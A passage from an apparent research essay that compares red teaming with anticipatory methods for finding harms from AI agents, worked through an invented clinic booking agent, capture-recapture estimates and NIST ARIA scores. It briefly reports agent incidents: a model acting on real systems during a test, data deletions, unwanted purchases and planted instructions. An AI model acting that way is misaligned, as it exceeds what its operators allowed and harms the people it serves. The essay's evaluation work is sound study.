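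The models' behaviour also contributed. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models do not behave as they should. By September it had changed its assessment, partly because it had rerun sections of the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A planning meeting could not have established this. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed it either, because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within its bounds.

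### Which methods point to which harms

The table compares methods by type of harm. No study has measured these differences directly, so the ratings are judgements based on how each method works and on the incidents above. "Yes" means a method's usual steps would lead people to consider the harm, and "depends" means that whether they would consider it varies with the participants, the story or the wording of the brief.

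Giving red teamers an open brief helps them find many of the sudden harms they would otherwise miss, but it helps little with the slow harms in the last two rows. For those slow harms, the case for anticipatory methods rests mostly on reasoning because incident records contain few examples.

| Type of harm | Red teaming, attacks only | Red teaming, open brief | Speculative design | Anticipatory technology ethics | Value sensitive design | Pre-mortem |
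|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants instructions (EchoLeak) | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| An ordinary task ends in a deletion or purchase (Replit, Operator) | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent harms someone who does not use it (Shambaugh) | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| A test reaches real systems (Claude) | No | Depends | No | No | No | Yes |
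| Staff gradually stop checking the agent's work | No | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Some people gradually lose access to a service | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |

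## When does an imagined harm count as a finding?

A red team can support its findings with a log, but a workshop that predicts patients will stop booking appointments after they pay a fee can support that prediction only with reasoning. Red teamers tend to call such a prediction a hypothesis and ask for proof. Supporters of anticipatory methods reply that this standard excludes every harm that takes a year to develop, and that a clinic that waits for proof will get it only after patients have been harmed.

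A log, however, shows that a failure can happen but not how often it will. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests. A workshop's list shows which harms its participants find plausible. Either method can raise false alarms or miss real harms.

| Result | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
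| The red team causes a harm | The agent can do this | The testers had knowledge or access that real people lack |
| The red team causes no harm | The harm is uncommon under the test's conditions | The harm is rare, slow or outside the brief |
| The workshop names a harm | The participants find it plausible | The agent cannot cause it, or people will not behave as imagined |
| The workshop does not name a harm | Very little | Nobody present knew that part of the work |

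### How far a result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds of danger before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it.

A model that produces something harmful once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without doing so, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. If the rate were one in 100, the chance would be only 0.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. These figures assume independent attempts. If one tester writes 400 messages and adjusts each after reading the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial.

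Kaur leaves structured expert judgement for later work, but the same arithmetic applies to a workshop. Suppose workshops name "the agent leaks private data" for 90% of agents that would leak data and 85% of those that wouldn't. Naming that harm then multiplies the odds that the agent leaks data by only about 1.06. If workshops name "a hectic day at reception triggers false fees" for 30% of agents with that flaw and 3% of agents without it, naming it multiplies the odds of that flaw by 10. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure, but they suggest why a harm that depends on details of this clinic deserves more weight than one people would list for any agent.

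The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will wrongly charge 200 patients $40 each. The expected loss is $800, so a $300 review step is worth buying even though the harm probably won't happen. Claiming that the workshop *found* a harm the red team missed takes stronger evidence, because that is a claim about what this agent would do.

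### When the warning works

If the clinic adds the review step and the agent never charges anyone wrongly, the prediction will not have come true. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that such a forecast is wrong only in a narrow sense and that the process has succeeded. They would judge a team by how it looked for harms, what it recorded and how it responded, and they want policymakers to consider that process when deciding whether the team should have foreseen a harm.

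This avoids penalizing a warning that prevented the harm. But a team that followed every recommended step would get the same credit for spending money to prevent something that was never going to happen. For the fee, the clinic could check whether the review step had prevented a harm by switching it off on a test copy and leaving a day's arrivals blank. It can't test a slow harm this way because the test would need real patients, but a group of clinics could introduce a remedy at different times and compare results.

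### Ratings and reproduction

The quickest check on an imagined harm is to ask experts how likely and how serious it is. Experts often disagree, as the raters did in Wang and colleagues' Farsight experiment. Hospitals have had the same problem with failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff list the ways each step of a process could fail and score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

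Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe seven people who scored possible failures in a lung radiotherapy service. On 17 of the first 34 failures, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. They settled the differences in a meeting, which gave each failure an agreed score but did not show that the score was right.

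Teams usually multiply the three scores to rank the failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that this is unsound because the scales put failures in order without measuring the distance between them, so the products have no clear meaning. For example, with severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point for severity raises the first product to 256 but the second to only 216.

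Experts rule out a harm more reliably when they can point to a fact about the system. For example, the clinic's engineer can say that the agent cannot delete a diagnosis because it has no access to medical records.

Reproducing the harm in a test copy of the clinic is stronger evidence than a rating, because it shows that the failure imagined in the workshop can happen, though not that it has harmed anyone. A failed attempt to reproduce it is harder to interpret, because the copy may differ from the real clinic in whatever would cause the harm. Test copies can't reproduce slow harms, so the main evidence about those is what happens later.

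### Scoring old predictions

AI researchers have written down many predictions of harm that someone could check against later events. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked for a statement of possible harms with every paper. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read early versions of 35 accepted papers. In some statements, researchers ruled out any harm to society, while in others they said it would depend on users' motives. The review came too soon to check the statements against what happened.

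Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Whose Risks Count?*, using the warnings that companies must give investors. They matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' earlier filings. In 45% of cases, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. For system failures, such as errors and security flaws, the share was 62%.

That 62% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly swapped the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 54% of system failures still matched a warning, so much of the apparent foresight didn't depend on a link between a particular warning and a particular incident. For harms to society, such as disinformation, 29% matched after the swaps, compared with 1% in the real data. Companies write these filings for investors, so this gap reflects what they have to disclose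 more than what they could imagine.

The result also depended on the matching rule. With 24 types of risk, half of the incidents were of a type the company had not disclosed either before the incident or in its next filing. That share fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and would have been 26% if a warning about any AI harm had counted. Nearly half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI overall.

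*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared two lists of risks, one from developers' model documentation and one from research frameworks, with incidents reported in the news. Neither list consisted of dated predictions. Malicious use made up 4% of the developers' risks and 17% of the researchers', but 22% of the incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the incidents. Slow harms seldom make the news, so this gap doesn't show that the researchers' extra concern was a false alarm.

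Other fields have scored forecasts more directly. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) checked UK developers' predictions about the environmental effects of their projects. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, revisited a list of emerging threats and opportunities for wildlife conservation. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study of technology forecasts that each named a year. The two hospital studies compared staff members' lists with reported incidents.

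| Source | What people predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 865 environmental effects of 28 projects | 488 could be checked, and 383 of those were accurate or nearly so |
| Sutherland and colleagues | 15 emerging issues, listed in 2009 | 5 had widespread effects, 6 moderate and 1 low; 3 had not emerged |
| *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* | Technological events by a stated year | 38–39% succeeded up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
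| Shebl and colleagues | Failures in the use of two antibiotics | 13 of 22 incidents were of a type the teams had named |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 failures in lung radiotherapy | 25 of 38 incidents matched a named failure |

The success rates vary partly because the studies used different standards. Wood and colleagues' 383 accurate predictions are 79% of those they could check but only 44% of all their predictions. A forecast that names a year is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that an issue will matter. Eight of the nine people who reviewed the list in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* were also among its authors.

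The hospital studies start from incidents, so they show which problems the teams failed to predict. The teams in Shebl and colleagues' study did not list omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. In radiotherapy, a team of clinical specialists failed to predict 13 incidents, nine of which were delays or problems with appointment times. A booking agent would cause these kinds of problems.

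### Hindsight and sealed lists

Both hospital teams had an advantage over real forecasters. Shebl and colleagues' teams met in 2009 and the incidents dated from 2006 to January 2009, so participants may have remembered some of them. The radiotherapy service was already running, and its first list drew on earlier risk assessments. The problems the teams failed to predict are therefore stronger evidence about the method than the ones they predicted.

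Even without such memories, knowing the outcome can distort the scoring. Boyarskaya and colleagues observe that failures can be hard to foresee even when they seem predictable afterwards. Suppose participants in the clinic's workshop wrote "patients lose trust in the agent". After a leak of private messages, a scorer would be tempted to count that entry as a hit, though it would also have matched a wrongful fee or a rude email.

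The clinic could remove some of the temptation by sealing its pre-mortem list before the agent starts work. Participants can give the list to someone outside the clinic or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the list. For safety evaluations, Kaur similarly recommends that developers register the harms they will test for and their decision rules before they decide whether to release a model.

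Sealing the list doesn't make a vague entry testable, so each entry should name who will be harmed, what they will lose and by when. For example, "By the end of June, patients who telephone will wait at least three days longer than patients who email" could turn out to be false. One group would record the year's harms without seeing the list, and another would match the recorded harms to the entries.

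The clinic should also seal a comparison list written for a different agent, such as one that books restaurant tables. If that list gets nearly as many hits, the workshop's success came mostly from worries that fit any booking system. The random swaps in Allmendinger and colleagues' study served much the same purpose.

The workshop would have to report a serious danger at once rather than hide it for a year to protect the experiment. Testers could still try to reproduce the harm on a copy of the agent without the fix. Sealed scoring would then cover only the harms that the clinic could reasonably wait to learn about.

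### What one method adds

A method's contribution is the number of confirmed harms that only it found. The comparison requires that the methods cost the same and that a rule for deciding when two entries describe the same harm is set beforehand.

The rule for matching workshop harms to red-team findings can change the answer considerably. Suppose the red team reports that the agent ignores cancellations from unfamiliar addresses, and the workshop reports that a daughter cannot cancel her father's appointment. Both reports have the same cause, and one repair might fix both, but the people affected differ. A clinic should match by cause if it wants to know what to repair, and by the person harmed if it wants to know whom it has overlooked.

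Potts and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they compared two hazard workshops at the clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. In one, five staff spent two hours considering what would happen if each step of the service went wrong, and they named 61 risks. In the other, five others spent six hours on failure mode and effects analysis and named 72. On the first list, 33 risks had no match on the second, and 42 on the second had no match on the first. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.48) and then added a category for partial matches.

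The longer session found more risks, but the shorter one found more than twice as many per hour of staff time. The comparison is rough because the six hours also included rating the risks and deciding which needed action.

A harm that only one team found may also reflect the team more than its method. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and identified few of the same risks. The clinic should therefore compare the workshop with a second red team. If the second red team adds 15 new harms and the workshop adds 20, the advantage of using a different method is five harms, not 20.

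### Estimating the harms nobody found

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many harms both methods missed. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. If one method finds *n*₁ harms, the other finds *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

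Suppose the red team finds 40 harms and the workshop finds 30, with 10 on both lists. The workshop has found a quarter of the red team's harms. If it has also found a quarter of all harms, there are 120 in total. The two lists contain 60 different harms, which leaves an estimated 60 that neither group found.

The calculation assumes that a harm on the red team's list is as likely as any other to be on the workshop's list. That is a poor assumption for two methods chosen to find different harms. In the invented example below, the agent can cause 85 harms in total. The red team finds most of the sudden failures, and the workshop finds half of the slow harms.

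| | Real total | Red team | Workshop | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden failures | 45 | 36 | 10 | 8 | 45 |
| Slow harms | 40 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All harms together | 85 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 120 |

The combined lists again give 120, although only 25 harms remain unseen. The methods' different strengths reduced the overlap, and the formula estimates more undiscovered harms when the overlap is small. Estimating each kind of harm separately gives the right answer here because the two methods are independent within each kind. If the red team could not find any slow harms, there would be no overlap from which to estimate their number.

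Imaginary harms also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the workshop's 30 entries describe things the agent cannot do, and none of those is on the red team's list, removing them cuts the estimate from 120 to 80. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to citation links in mathematics, identifies the same two causes of inflation. It adds that the estimate is too low when some items are easier to find than others. Two teams that both notice the obvious harms will share many entries and may wrongly conclude that few harms remain to be found.

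A user can't tell from a capture-recapture estimate that one of its assumptions has failed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many actions were missing from AI agents' logs, where the true number was known. In one setting, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true count when he matched records by exact identifiers, but only 40% did when he matched them by what the action did. Harms have no identifiers, so a clinic can match them only by description.

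Potts and colleagues estimated that their clinic had 190 risks in total, counting each partial match as half. The same formula, which adjusts for small numbers, gives about 260 if only full matches count and about 150 if partial matches count fully. This range is enough to show that neither list was complete, but a manager can't use it to determine how many harms remain.

### A trial on one agent

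None of the studies discussed so far ran a red team and an anticipatory workshop on the same AI agent. Potts and colleagues come closest, but they compared two workshops on a service run by people. A fair trial would need these steps:

1. Freeze one version of the agent, with its permissions, and write the description that the workshops will receive.
2. Assign people at random to several red teams and several workshops, and give every team the same budget. The red teams' budget must cover the cost of building a test copy.
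3. Give half of the red teams an open brief, so that the trial does not mistake a narrow brief for a limit of the method.
4. Seal every list before release, along with the matching rule and the main measure of success.
5. Have judges who do not know the source of each harm merge the lists, and publish how often they disagreed.
6. Try to reproduce the sudden harms on a copy, and follow the slow ones for a year at several clinics.
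7. Report the confirmed harms that only one method found, and the share of each method's list that the checks failed to confirm.

The number of teams matters more than the length of their lists. If three workshops and three red teams were equally able, every workshop would outscore every red team by luck one time in 20. With four of each, the chance falls to one in 70.

The sixth step is the most expensive. Organizers could finish a trial of sudden harms in a few weeks without any patients, but it would leave out the slow harms, where anticipatory methods have their strongest claim. To include slow harms, organizers would need to install the agent at enough clinics to separate its effects from ordinary changes in how patients book, and compare those clinics with similar ones that go without it for the year.

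## Can imagined harms be turned into tests of a running agent?

A team can hold a workshop to propose harms, test the agent for those it can reproduce, and then correct both the list of harms and the tests using records from real use. Each step provides information the others lack. The receptionists and patients in the workshop know how people live and work, but not what the agent will do. Tests show what the agent does, but only in situations somebody thought to test. Records from real use show how often those situations arise, but by then the agent may have harmed someone.

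*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-stage version of this sequence. It resembles red teaming done throughout a system's life, but it starts with the concerns of people outside the development team. Evaluators design tests around those concerns, run them with a wide range of people and explain the results to those who make decisions about the system. Monitoring after launch then restarts the cycle. Each stage ends with a document that the next stage uses, so a reader can trace a score back to the concern behind it. The case for the method still rests on reasoning, because Schwartz and colleagues illustrate it with an invented school and report no results from a completed cycle.

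### From a worry to a pass mark

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes the first stage in more detail. The team turns a loose concern into a "construct", an explicit definition of the behaviour or outcome to measure. The team also describes how the system could produce it, lists observable signs of it, and separates the questions a computer test can answer from those that only real use can answer.

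*Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, turns teachers' worry that students rely too much on an AI quiz tool into tests. Students take a quiz that the tool has written, and evaluators keep the quiz, the answers and the log. A scorer marks as true or false the statement that a student asked the tool to check an answer. Red teamers test the same worry by trying to make the tool hand over a finished essay without any outlining or drafting. This school is invented too, so the example shows that a vague worry can become a test, but not that the test would predict how much students learn.

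Suppose someone at the clinic's workshop says that the agent will charge people with irregular work unfairly. That claim is too vague to test, so the engineer asks how it would happen, and a patient who works in a warehouse explains. Every Friday he learns his shifts for the next week. On Tuesday he emails that he can't make his Thursday appointment and asks for another day. The agent offers three slots next week and keeps the old appointment until he picks one. He can't pick one before Friday, so he doesn't reply. On Thursday the calendar shows a missed appointment, and the agent charges him $40.

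| Part of the test | For the clinic agent |
|---|---|
| Affected person | A patient who learns next week's shifts on Friday |
| Trigger | On Tuesday he asks to move Thursday's appointment, but he does not choose a new slot |
| Observable outcome | A $40 charge, although he wrote more than 24 hours ahead |
| Test environment | A copy of the inbox and calendar with invented patients, a payment system that only records charges, and a clock that testers can move forward |
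| Change | In one version the patient picks a slot within ten minutes; in the other he stays silent until Friday |
| Pass criterion | No charge in 300 differently worded runs of the silent version, and a charge in all 50 runs where a patient misses an appointment without writing |

The second half of the criterion stops the agent from passing by never charging anyone. If the 300 runs are independent and the agent makes no mistake in any of them, the clinic can be 95% confident that the agent would wrongly charge fewer than about 1% of such patients.

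Suppose instead that the agent wrongly charges 2 of 100 patients who reply quickly and 40 of 100 who stay silent. The two versions differ only in the reply, so the clinic knows what to fix. The agent should cancel the old appointment as soon as a patient says he can't come.

The test does not show how many patients have jobs like this. After launch, the clinic could count disputed fees and ask those patients what happened. It might learn that most had cancelled by telephone and that a receptionist had written the cancellation on paper. Neither the workshop nor the test had covered this, so the clinic would add it to both.

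### Tests with no attacker

The warehouse worker has no hostile intent, and a benchmark made up entirely of attacks, such as *InjecAgent*, would not include him. Kumar and colleagues write that covering failures without an adversary would require changes to workload, state, permissions and recovery. At the clinic, these might be:

- Workload: 300 messages arrive after a holiday weekend, and some patients write twice because nobody has answered.
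- State: two patients have the same name, or nobody has recorded Monday's arrivals.
- Permissions: an update removes the agent's right to edit the calendar but leaves its right to charge cards.
- Recovery: the calendar goes offline after the agent has deleted an appointment but before it has booked the new one.

A workshop can help to choose the changes, because receptionists know what the morning after a holiday is like.

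The clearest published result is from Wang, Alam and colleagues, who recreated the Replit deletion without malicious input. The deletions stopped when the tests used a temporary database, so the comparison showed both a failure and a possible remedy.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* automates the search for such failures by repeatedly rewording a harmless instruction to an agent that operates a computer. The software scores each attempt for harm, records which actions were harmful or safe, and determines whether to keep refining the wording. This can show that a failure is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary requests cause harm, because the wordings are selected for causing it.

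*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) is a fixed set of tests for coding agents. Each test alters an existing task, keeping the original check on whether the agent did the job and adding a program that checks for a particular harm. The benchmark counts the cases where an agent completes the task but also causes harm, which a user who looked only at the finished work might miss. The harms are drawn from existing tasks and from what agents do when they attempt them. A workshop could add harms that this process is unlikely to find, since the agent's behaviour doesn't show when a warehouse worker learns his shifts.

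A test can involve an adversary even when the user's request is harmless. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), users give innocent instructions but the agent's environment contains harmful content, so the test is closer to prompt injection.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues made a more ordinary change, adding discount, best-seller and similar badges to the websites for six of the 14 tasks. These promotions swayed their agents. Agents given no values or preferences tended to take the shortest route through the task. The study measured choices rather than harms, but the clinic could use the same design to test whether an agent told only to fill the calendar favours patients who reply fastest.

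### Three kinds of testing side by side

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined red teaming with two other kinds of testing in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms what an application can do, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use.

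*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications were chatbots rather than agents, and had to plan trips, plan meals or discuss television series without spoilers. Model testing used fixed prompts, only three of them for television. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, while field testers chatted until they had the information they needed. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers combined the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers with experts' annotations of the conversations.

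NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications, from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The overall scores combine different questions for each kind of testing. For the other two measures, annotators considered the same question in every kind of testing.

| Application | Measure | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Overall | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
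| | Broken rules | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| | Out-of-date information | 0.00 | 3.18 | 2.81 |
| Television guide | Overall | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| | Broken rules | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| | Out-of-date information | 2.17 | 3.59 | 4.11 |
| Meal planner | Overall | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| | Broken rules | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| | Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 3.35 | 5.12 |

For each application, a different kind of testing gave the highest overall score. Red teaming scored higher than field testing on broken rules for all three applications, while field testing scored higher on out-of-date information for two of them. NIST had told the red teamers to break the rules, so this fits the argument that red teamers find what they are told to look for.

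However, the evidence is thin. The groups were small, and the scores come without uncertainty estimates. Greenberg and colleagues also give several possible reasons for the meal planner's high score in model testing. Field testers may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

ARIA did not compare any of these with an anticipatory method. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the pilot's team chose to study impacts that could occur in many sectors. But NIST asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside their assigned scenario, and every group in a trial of coverage should be asked the same question.

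The Decoder reports that the October 2024 exercise whose results the government never published was also part of ARIA. NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), sets out four stages for building a custom assessment and covers agents. A planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations followed in September.

### Harms that take months to appear

Some harms are hard to turn into tests because they are changes in people or institutions. Holmes and colleagues give the example of a railway company that wants to use AI to screen job applicants. Its managers might ask whether employees are losing critical skills, or whether the tool is shifting liability to frontline workers. A short test can check for a condition that makes such a harm more likely, but detecting the harm itself requires observation over time.

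| Harm | What a short test could show | What clinics could measure in use |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Whether new receptionists can run the calendar without the agent | Their errors when they do so for one morning every three months |
| Dependence | Whether booking continues during a planned outage | Whether each later outage causes longer delays |
| Shift of power at work | Whether a receptionist can reverse the agent's decisions | How often receptionists do so, and whether managers then overrule them |
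| Effects of many agents | Whether ten simulated clinics' agents keep offering slots to the same patients | Duplicate bookings and waiting times across the town |

Schwartz and colleagues recommend studies that follow people over time, and suggest recruiting people who do not use AI. A study of the clinic would therefore include patients who only telephone. It would also need other clinics for comparison, since receptionists might make more errors just because experienced staff had left.

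Monitoring can itself shift power, because a manager who receives a count of each receptionist's errors could use it to discipline them. Schwartz and colleagues say that monitoring should not become continuous surveillance of individuals and that organizations should collect only the data they need. Reporting only a total would barely help in a clinic with two receptionists, so someone outside the clinic might have to keep the records.

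### Too vague, too late or too neat

Critics object that workshops produce statements nobody can test. *Reality Check* (2025) partly supports them, noting that people who build machine-learning systems struggle to turn real-world concepts into precise, measurable ones. The warehouse example needed both a patient who knew about shifts and an engineer who kept asking how the charge would happen. A workshop missing either one might have gone no further than calling the outcome "unfair".

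Pressure to be precise can also produce a bad test. Holmes and colleagues warn against measures that look rigorous but stop measuring what they are meant to. For example, if the clinic counts complaints to measure patients' trust, the score will improve when unhappy patients give up and go elsewhere.

A team may also lack the time or authority to act. Schwartz and colleagues concede that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. Even teams that find problems early may leave them unfixed, as most of the video game developers did after their pre-mortems. A test result might be harder to dismiss than a story, but the managers in China stopped a red team even after it had broken into a weather system.

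At the clinic, only the vendor can change how the agent handles old appointments, and only the practice manager can change the fee. Each test should therefore specify who must respond to a failure and what happens until they do. If the agent fails the fee test, for example, it could lose access to patients' cards until it passes.

The hardest objection is that no number of test runs can settle a conflict between values. The fee test takes the 24-hour rule for granted. A patient who learns on Wednesday evening that he must work on Thursday morning cannot give 24 hours' notice, so the agent correctly charges him the fee and passes the test. Suppose shift workers are a fifth of the clinic's patients but pay three quarters of these fees. The manager could still cite the agent's perfect score in reply to the workshop participants who complained of unfairness. Excusing shift workers would help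 them but hurt patients who could have used the empty slots.

Greenberg and colleagues offer a partial remedy with "measurement trees", which show the separate results beneath a total score. This makes a conflict easier to see, but someone still has to decide how to combine the results. ARIA's overall risk score is the highest of the scores from the three kinds of testing, which is 6.30 for the meal planner, whereas the average would be 4.16. Instead of a total, the clinic could report wrongful charges and charges that followed the rule separately, each broken down by patients' working patterns, and record who chose the 24-hour rule and who objected to it.
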